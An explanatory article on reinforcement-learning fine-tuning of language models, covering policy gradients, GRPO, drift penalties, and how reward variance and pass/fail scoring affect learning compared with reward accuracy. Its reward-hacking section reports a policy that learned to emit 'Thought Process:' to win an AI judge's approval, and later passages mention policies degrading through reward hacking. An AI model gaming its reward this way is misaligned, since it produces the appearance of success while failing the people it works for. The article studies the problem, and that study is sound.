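# How the Variance, Smoothness and Scale of a Reward Affect Fine-Tuning, Compared with Its Correctness

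## How a reward score becomes a change in the model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, after its first round of training. The model produces several outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to score than to demonstrate, like a helpful tone or a correct answer to a maths problem. Because the algorithm works with the numbers themselves, their spacing, noise and scale affect what the model learns, as does their correctness, meaning whether better outputs get higher scores. Most discussion of rewards concerns correctness, and how much the other properties matter by comparison is less well understood.

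### Policies and rewards

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to every possible output $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training as a loop. The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, a reward scores them, and an optimizer uses those scores to adjust $\theta$ slightly.

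The *true reward* is the score the designer wants an output to earn. Usually nobody can compute it during training, so training uses a *proxy reward* instead. One common proxy is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns to predict preferences from pairs of outputs in which a person or an AI has marked the better one. A rule-based *verifier* is a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against unit tests. A *judge* is a language model instructed to grade outputs. *Image metrics* range from simple distances between two images to neural scores of quality. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) used neural scores in one setting and a rule-based check of things like object counts and colours in another.

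*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) counts even a rule-based check as a proxy for the true reward, because maths checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and unit tests never cover everything a program might do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives a simple example. The answers 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, but a checker that compares strings of characters may accept one and reject the other.

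### The objective and the drift penalty

In its standard form, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the expected reward: the average proxy score, with each output weighted by how likely the policy is to produce it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, of which the training system keeps a frozen copy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

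$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

To estimate the KL divergence, the training code samples an output from the policy and compares its log-probability under the policy and the starting model. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, and an output whose probability hasn't changed contributes zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reward.

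According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty guards against degraded language, over-optimization of the reward and the loss of earlier skills. Many developers now leave it out. In his 2026 lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert notes that the recipes for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models omit it. In his group's work on an agent that operates a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the group set $\beta$ to zero in the final recipe.

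The penalty can also make training unstable. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems, using two estimators of the divergence and placing each either in the reward or directly in the loss. Two of the four combinations led to instability or collapse, so the reward isn't always the cause when a training run goes wrong.

### From a score to an update

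Set the penalty aside for a moment and fix one prompt. The expected reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y).$$

Nobody can evaluate this sum, because there are far too many possible outputs, and in this form it isn't an average that anyone could estimate by sampling from the policy. An identity from calculus fixes that. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$,

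$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

This is the *policy gradient*. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole survey of training methods on it. Each sampled output $y$ contributes a direction, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, in which moving the parameters makes that output more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them.

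The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so the update can be computed just as well with a program that prints 0 or 1 as with a differentiable neural network. Doubling an output's score doubles that output's contribution to the update.

As it stands, the estimate is very noisy. For example, suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, A and B, which are equally likely and score 10 and 11. Its one parameter is the log-odds of A, so $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. A sample of A then gives a gradient estimate of +5, and a sample of B gives −5.5. The average is −0.25, which correctly points toward B, but any single estimate mostly reflects which output was sampled. Subtracting 10.5 from both scores removes the noise without changing the average, because every sample then gives exactly −0.25.

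The number 10.5 is a *baseline*. Subtracting one is harmless in general, as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled output, because the direction term averages to zero over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so their changes sum to zero. The score minus the baseline, $r(y)-b$, is called the *advantage*. Training pushes an output's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Real cases are rarely as simple as the example with A and B, and a baseline normally reduces the noise without removing it.

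### A group of eight answers

The remaining problem is where to get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, uses their average score as the baseline, and divides by their standard deviation:

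$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In the basic version, every token (word or word fragment) of output $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The full method also limits how much an update can gain by changing a token's probability and puts the drift penalty in the loss. The original run used groups of 64 outputs and a $\beta$ of 0.04.

Suppose a policy answers a maths question eight times and gets two answers right, and a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for $k$ right answers out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is $\sqrt{12}/8=0.433$ here. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433,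 or −0.58. Each right answer is pushed up more strongly than each wrong answer is pushed down, but the eight advantages sum to zero because there are more wrong answers.

Bay and Yearick prove that the update from such a group simplifies to

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ of the right and the wrong answers, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, 0.433 in the example. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and the group produces no update.

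Including an output's own score in the group mean has little effect, although it seems to break the condition on baselines. Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are $(G-1)/G$ times what they would be if the baseline left that score out. Here that constant is 7/8, and adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes what the training maximizes.

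### Accuracy and the three variances

The usual measure of a reward's correctness is its *accuracy*. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of outputs. With $r$ for the proxy and $r^*$ for the true reward,

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\Big].$$

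A proxy reward's accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. A tie counts as an error unless the true reward also ties, so a proxy with only two possible values loses accuracy whenever it gives two outputs the same score and the true reward does not. Accuracy also depends a good deal on which pairs are used. In experiments, one reward model ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on outputs from a public preference dataset, but only 58.7% on outputs from the policy it would be used to train.

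"Variance" is a more treacherous word, since people use it for three different quantities.

*Reward variance* is the spread of scores over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce for one prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r])^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

The right-hand form is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs. For a pass/fail reward and a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, or 0.1875 at a success rate of one in four. Reward variance depends on both the reward and the policy, so the same reward can separate one model's outputs well and another's hardly at all. Multiplying every score by $c$ also multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so comparing the variances of different rewards makes sense only when the rewards are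 on a common scale.

*Reward noise* is random error in an individual score. Gupta and Joshi treat an error as random if it is independent of the prompt and the output, given the correct verdict. For example, a checker that reversed one in ten verdicts at random would have reward noise. Always rejecting decimals would be a different defect, because those errors depend on the output.

*Gradient noise* is the variation in the estimated update that comes from using a finite sample of outputs. It exists even with a perfect reward. If a policy answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, a group of eight outputs contains exactly two correct answers in only about 31% of draws. In about 10% of draws it contains none and provides no learning signal. Larger groups and good baselines reduce gradient noise, but they don't change the reward variance or correct individual scores.

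In reinforcement learning, "variance" more often means gradient noise, and Razin and colleagues warn against confusing this with reward variance. The distinction matters because a developer generally wants less gradient noise but enough reward variance to tell outputs apart.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and co-workers in which the reward came from a language-model judge that favored replies that open like a piece of reasoning. During training, 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded even though it answered no question.

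Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this strict condition only if one of them is constant. For a useful but imperfect proxy, what matters in practice is therefore how easily training finds a hack. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must be reasonable to begin with. Training on a score unrelated to the goal also ends badly, but that is a bad choice of reward rather than reward hacking.

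### Rewards that agree on the ranking

A reward's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but the model's update depends on the distances between them. Suppose two rewards score the same four outputs and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

| Output | First reward | Advantage | Second reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −0.85 |
| B | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.57 |
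| C | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | −0.28 |
| D | 4 | +1.34 | 10 | +1.70 |

The two rewards rank these outputs identically, so they have the same accuracy on them whatever the true reward is. But the first reward pushes output C up, and the second pushes it down.

Razin and colleagues built a pair of this kind at full scale. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, then made a second version that ranked outputs identically but put their scores closer together. Both have an accuracy of 1.000. On a common scale, the reward variance for a language model of 2.8 billion parameters was 0.256 with the original and 0.111 with the compressed version. Training on the compressed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which misranked over a third of the pairs drawn from the policy's own outputs. They also prove that low reward variance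 slows learning however accurate the reward is. Other properties of the scores therefore matter too, and the question is which ones, and how much each matters compared with correctness.

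## Reward variance and the speed of learning

The compressed reward in the experiment above put every pair of outputs in the right order, but the policy still learned slowly from it because the updates were small. When the outputs a policy is likely to produce all score about the same, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the expected reward, so the gradient is close to zero. A few lines of algebra give the gradient's exact size for very simple policies and an upper limit on its size for language models.

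### A policy with one parameter

Take a policy that either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. Its only parameter $\theta$ is the log-odds of success, so

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}},\qquad J=p,\qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p).$$

The slope of the expected reward equals the reward variance, which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A policy with a 1% success rate therefore barely changes, even though it has almost everything left to learn. The slope is just as small at 99%, but by then the policy has almost nothing left to learn.

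The effect on training time is large. Gradient ascent in small steps moves $\theta$ at speed $p(1-p)$ and therefore $p$ at speed $p^2(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 2% takes about 51 units of training time, and raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 501.

The slope equals the variance here because the scores are 0 and 1. If success instead scores $a$ and failure scores a lower number $b$, the slope is $p(1-p)(a-b)$ and the variance is $p(1-p)(a-b)^2$. The slope is therefore $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the standard deviation, which is at most half the standard deviation. A similar limit holds for richer policies.

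### A list of outputs

Now give the policy a list of possible outputs, each with its own adjustable number $\theta_y$. A *softmax* turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Raising $\theta_y$ makes $y$ more likely and everything else a little less likely, and the effect on the expected reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big).$$

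An output contributes to the gradient only if it is both reasonably probable and different in score from the average. The length of a vector is at most the sum of the sizes of its components, and an average distance from the mean is at most the standard deviation. Hence

$$\|\nabla J\|\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)\,|r(y)-J|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]}.$$

Suppose nearly every output scores 0.2 and one in ten thousand scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.008, so the gradient can't be longer than that, even though the policy could score much higher. The sum in the middle of the inequality is smaller still, about 0.00016. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the gradient, so the gradient can be small even when the variance is high.

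Diverse outputs don't help the policy learn if they all get the same score, as when a model produces sixteen very different nonsensical outputs that all score 0. For this reason, *VCRL* (2025), which chooses training prompts by their reward variance, argues against using the randomness of the policy's text as a guide. With pass/fail scores, reward variance is highest for prompts where the policy succeeds about half the time.

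For pass/fail rewards, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ cancels only part of the effect of reward variance. The update in Bay and Yearick's formula still has a factor of $\sigma$, which would be $\sigma^2$ without the division. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives a matching upper limit on the length of the gradient.

### The bound for language models

A language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each output. It produces a text token by token, and the same parameters affect all texts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a weaker limit that holds anyway. For rewards between −1 and 1,

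$$\|\nabla J\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma\cdot\mathrm{std}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the output length in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's raw scores for the next token respond to its parameters.

The exponent comes from splitting the outputs into two sets, according to whether their reward lies within a distance $c$ of the mean. Outputs within $c$ contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient, since their rewards hardly differ. Outputs further away can each contribute more, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so together they add at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c=\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, which is the standard deviation to the power 2/3.

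The same limit holds for PPO, plus a term that is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and depends on how far the policy has moved since then. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't fix the problem because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with well-separated scores still outweigh a prompt with nearly equal ones.

### Prompts on which training stalls

How much this matters in practice depends on how common such prompts are. Razin, Zhou and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets from the GRUE benchmark, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no spread. In NarrativeQA, for instance, the model should answer a question about a passage, but a model that has only been pretrained often continues the passage instead, so all its outputs get about the same poor score.

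Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on prompts whose initial rewards varied little. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its change in reward was 0.48 with reinforcement learning. It was 0.05 with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on reference answers and doesn't need scores to vary. On the film-review dataset IMDB, where most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

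The difficulty might instead be exploration: good answers may be so rare that the policy never samples one, even if the true gradient is adequate. To test this, the group built classification tasks with so few labels that the gradient could be computed exactly. They first taught a network several random labels for each example. In the second phase, only one label per example earned +1 and the others earned −1, and for some examples the network had never learned the rewarded label. On these examples, reinforcement learning still made little progress in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, the group proved that the time needed grows at least as $1/\mathrm{std}^2$ with reinforcement learning, compared with $\ln(1/\mathrm{std})$ with supervised training.

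On NarrativeQA, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a training reward of 0.101. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10 to 1,000, sampling more randomly, or adding a bonus for randomness lowered the reward. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the final reward to 0.537. Some of that increase came from the supervised phase itself, but the gain made during reinforcement learning also grew, by a factor of roughly 5 to 18. For some datasets, a supervised phase with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual steps gave 96% of the reward that the full phase gave. The models were small by today's standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

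### From a small gradient to a long wait

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues closed this gap in 2025. They showed that when reward variance is low, it can also increase only slowly, so the policy stays on flat ground for a while. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

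$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is that of the proxy reward under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the drift penalty, the output length and the network. The result covers the true reward as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly moves can't improve on either.

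Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the time by ten. However, the formula is a poor guide to how long an actual run takes. $C$ shrinks with the square of the output length, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny for long texts.

A guarantee in the other direction would be more useful to a developer. *MMR1* (2025) offers one for the basic policy gradient algorithm, showing that the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. The constant of proportionality depends on the model, which weakens the guarantee considerably. In the one-parameter example, a small step improves the expected reward in proportion to the squared slope, and therefore to the *square* of the variance.

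### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A perfectly accurate reward can have arbitrarily low variance. Razin and colleagues use this to prove (Theorem 2) that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that is much faster. The slow reward ranks the outputs the policy is likely to produce correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The fast reward scores one good output far above the rest and ranks nearly all the others in the wrong order. With a thousand possible outputs, the fast reward's accuracy is at most 0.2%.

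The full version of the theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some rewards lead to fast learning and others to slow learning, so accuracy does not itself make learning slow. Learning under the inaccurate reward is fast only by comparison. The time it takes grows in inverse proportion to the initial probability of the one good output, which is minute if that output is a long text.

Theorem 3 shows that how quickly a policy learns from a reward depends on the policy, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose two outputs, $y$ and $y'$, are both good. One reward gives a high score to $y$ and the same low score to everything else, and another does this for $y'$. A policy that already produces $y$ fairly often but almost never produces $y'$ learns quickly from the first reward and can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The reverse holds for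 a policy that produces $y'$ fairly often but almost never $y$, even though the two policies can start with the same expected true reward.

The proofs of both theorems assume a *tabular* policy, one with a separate parameter for each output, as in the softmax example. Such a policy can't transfer what it learns about one output to similar outputs. The time bound for language models doesn't need this assumption, but all three results assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients.

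Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which probably makes the effect of low reward variance worse. In the one-parameter example with a 1% success rate and the mean reward as baseline, the average update is 0.0099, while the estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of 0.0975. Averaging about 97 samples reduces the standard deviation to the size of the average update. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales both equally, and in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues this didn't change the pattern of results.

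### The experiment with Pythia

The compressed reward was part of a larger experiment in which the group fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also trained five reward models that differed only in their training pairs. The first was trained only on pairs of outputs from the policy, the last only on pairs from the dataset, and the other three on mixtures of the two. The table lists these five with ArmoRM, the stand-in for the true reward, and its compressed version, all on a common scale.

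| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
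| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.834 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own outputs correlated at −0.283 with the true gain. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain best, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

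These correlations are computed from six reward models, the five trained ones and the compressed one. The rank correlation between variance and true gain is 0.714, which is below the 0.886 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with six points.

The six rewards also provide less evidence than they appear to, because variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs fall together from the top of the table to the bottom among the five trained models. Either could therefore explain the differences. Only the compressed reward, which was built to be accurate and flat, separates the two in these correlations. It is good evidence that extreme compression slows learning, but weaker evidence about whether variance or accuracy matters more among reward models that people would train in practice. The group notes that accuracy can correlate quite differently with reward gains in other collections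 of reward models.

The pattern also appeared with a smaller Pythia model, a different stand-in for the true reward and different data for the supervised phase, which favours the theory. However, the time bound, taken literally, differs by a factor of only 1.8 between the highest and lowest variances in the table, so the experiments test the direction of the predicted effect but not the formula.

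### Fast progress toward the wrong goal

High variance speeds up learning of whatever the proxy rewards, including its mistakes. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The reward model that raised the true reward most differed between policies, as Theorem 3 would suggest, and it wasn't always the most accurate one either.

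When the Pythia models were trained on a proxy for long enough, the true reward levelled off sooner than it did under direct training on the true reward, and it sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Models trained on accurate rewards also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the starting model. A high-variance, less accurate reward therefore has an advantage only in short runs, and the size of that advantage depends on when training stops.

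The variance of a reward doesn't matter for some uses, such as *best-of-N* selection, which generates $N$ outputs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so best-of-N with a perfectly accurate reward always returns the best of the $N$ outputs, even if their scores are very close.

### Accuracy benchmarks and training results

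This difference between selecting and training appears in tests of reward-model benchmarks, most of which measure accuracy. In most of its categories, *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives a reward model one good and three bad responses to each prompt and checks whether the good one scores highest. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with downstream task results when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses.

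The relationship was much weaker with PPO. The benchmark's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores did go with poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model. That fits the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, although this mismatch could also lower the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs.

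The plateau isn't evidence against the role of variance, because the theory is about how fast a policy learns. The developers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model over a range of training settings, which measures the best performance a policy reaches and largely hides how quickly it got there.

Other groups have found the same gap between selection and training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but reward models of similar accuracy could give quite different policies. Accuracy was generally a better guide for best-of-N than for PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that did about equally well at best-of-N. Under PPO, the policies trained with two of them soon degraded through reward hacking. Best-of-N can only choose among outputs that the original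 model produces, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did. It attributes this partly to more stable training, judging by how the policies drifted from their starting point.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), by contrast, found that accuracy was among the best predictors in its benchmark, which reached a 77% correlation with human preferences among the trained models. So accuracy can predict training results well for at least some collections of reward models and some test data, but it doesn't do so reliably. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and found that the correlation between accuracy and true gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even though they measured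 accuracy on the training prompts themselves. Scores from RewardBench 2 were even weaker predictors.

A refined measure of accuracy does not count a ranking mistake if the worse outputs all score below the policy's current average, since training will make those outputs less likely anyway. It usually predicted the true gain better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain also stayed below 0.4.

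### Does variance predict better?

Later tests of variance itself have mostly compared prompts or artificial rewards, and few have compared many reward models on one policy. *p1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a user's question. For ten questions from the AIME mathematics competition, the gain in training reward rose linearly with the reward variance among system prompts. Training on a single question with enough variance produced a gain, but training on the whole 2024 competition set did not.

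The study also separates the variance that arises because some system prompts are better than others from the variance that arises because the same system prompt leads to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Only the first kind helps the algorithm learn which system prompt to prefer. Total variance can therefore overstate how much there is to learn, and the same is true for any reward with random errors.

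*Learning from Failures* (2026) varied the spread of rewards directly in small-scale experiments. Its contrastive training method learns from the difference between good and bad outputs and includes a supervised term that restrains the policy. The improvement over supervised training alone tracked the reward variance divided by the weight on that term, as the theory behind the method predicts.

Some developers already adjust reward variance deliberately. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) increases the variance of the scores in GRPO without changing their mean or order. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps the scoring criteria separate during training. Merging them into one number gave an average variance over 16 responses of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone and 0.17 for accuracy alone. Merging compresses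 the scores because a response that does well on one criterion and badly on another ends up near the middle. But averaging can also cancel errors in the individual criteria, so the lower variance isn't necessarily a loss.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports the least encouraging result for variance. It compared gains on individual problems across independent training runs and found that largely the same problems improved each time, so the gains were consistent enough to be predictable. But the base model's success rate predicted the gain on a problem only weakly. With pass/fail scoring, the success rate determines the reward variance, and for hard problems the two rise together, so variance at the start can't have predicted the gains much better there. For one base model, all the signals available before training captured only 0.41 of the predictable differences in gains. Checkpoints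 from other groups' training runs captured more.

A long run gives the policy time to improve on problems it learns slowly, and progress on one problem can carry over to another. The starting variance also describes only the beginning of training, and Shang and colleagues constructed a case in which it is misleading. The best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a bad one −1, and the policy starts out producing them with probabilities of 0.1%, 93.9% and 6%. The variance of the true reward is then 0.18. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well has a variance of only 0.004, so it looks much worse for training.

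Yet when the best output is rare enough, a policy trained on the proxy reaches it sooner than one trained on the true reward. Under the true reward, the policy first moves its remaining probability to the mediocre output, which is common and better than average. The best output becomes even rarer, the reward variance collapses, and the policy is stuck for a long time. Under the proxy, only the best output scores above average, so it gains probability from the first step. The proof assumes a tabular policy, and the delay can disappear when the best and mediocre outputs are so similar that progress on one helps the other.

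## Pass/fail and graded rewards

Developers who train models on maths and code mostly use pass/fail rewards, which are either 0 or 1. A graded reward gives an almost correct output an intermediate score. The policy gradient does not need a smooth reward, so the common argument that graded rewards are better because gradient methods need smooth functions does not apply to it. A pass/fail reward can still hurt training, because it gives the same score to outputs of different quality.

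### Why a jump doesn't break the gradient

The expected reward is an average of fixed scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is therefore differentiable whenever those probabilities are, even if the score changes abruptly from one output to the next.

Suppose a policy has to click on a button 40 pixels wide and receives 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Its clicks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 pixels and mean $\theta$, the point where it aims. If the policy aims 100 pixels from the button's centre, 4.7% of its clicks hit, and if it aims 90 pixels away, 6.7% do. The success rate rises smoothly as the aim improves, even though the reward jumps at the button's edge.

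Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) did such a calculation exactly in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy draws a box around an object in a photograph by choosing each of four coordinates from 50 values, which gives 6.25 million possible boxes. They computed the probability and score of every box and differentiated only the probabilities. The same calculation would work with scores of 0 and 1.

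Some methods for training image generators differentiate the reward itself. They apply the chain rule from the score back through the output to the parameters, so they need the reward's derivative with respect to the output. For a pass/fail reward, that derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so these methods can't learn from it. The policy gradient can, because it needs only output probabilities that are smooth in the parameters.

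### Groups in which every output gets the same score

A jump in the reward becomes a problem when training has to estimate the gradient from samples. If the policy in the example aims 200 pixels from the button, only 0.015% of its clicks hit. The exact gradient still points toward the button, but with eight clicks per group, only about one group in 800 contains a hit. The other groups produce no update because all their clicks miss.

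For a success rate $p$ and a group of $G$ outputs, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

The formula is symmetric, so a policy with a 99% success rate gets as few mixed groups as one with a 1% success rate. Larger groups help mainly because they contain more samples. At a 1% success rate, eight separate groups of eight have the same 47% chance of containing at least one success as a single group of 64.

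A reward based on distance would rank eight misses from nearest to farthest, so the policy could learn from its first group which way to move. This works only if raising the intermediate scores brings the policy closer to success, which is usually true in clicking but may not be in arithmetic. If the right answer is 42, an answer of 41 can come from worse reasoning than an answer of 7.

### Filtering out uniform groups

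Developers who keep a pass/fail reward can discard the uniform groups and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized this approach, which it calls *dynamic sampling*. At each step it samples 16 answers to each of many maths problems, drops every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed groups. Without this step, the number of mixed groups would shrink as the policy improves, and the smaller effective batch would make the gradient noisier.

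The ByteDance team added its techniques one at a time to a model of 32 billion parameters. Filtering, added last, raised the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50, the largest increase from any of the techniques. The gain from filtering might have been different if the team had added the techniques in another order. The team reports that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps and because generation time depends mostly on the few longest answers.

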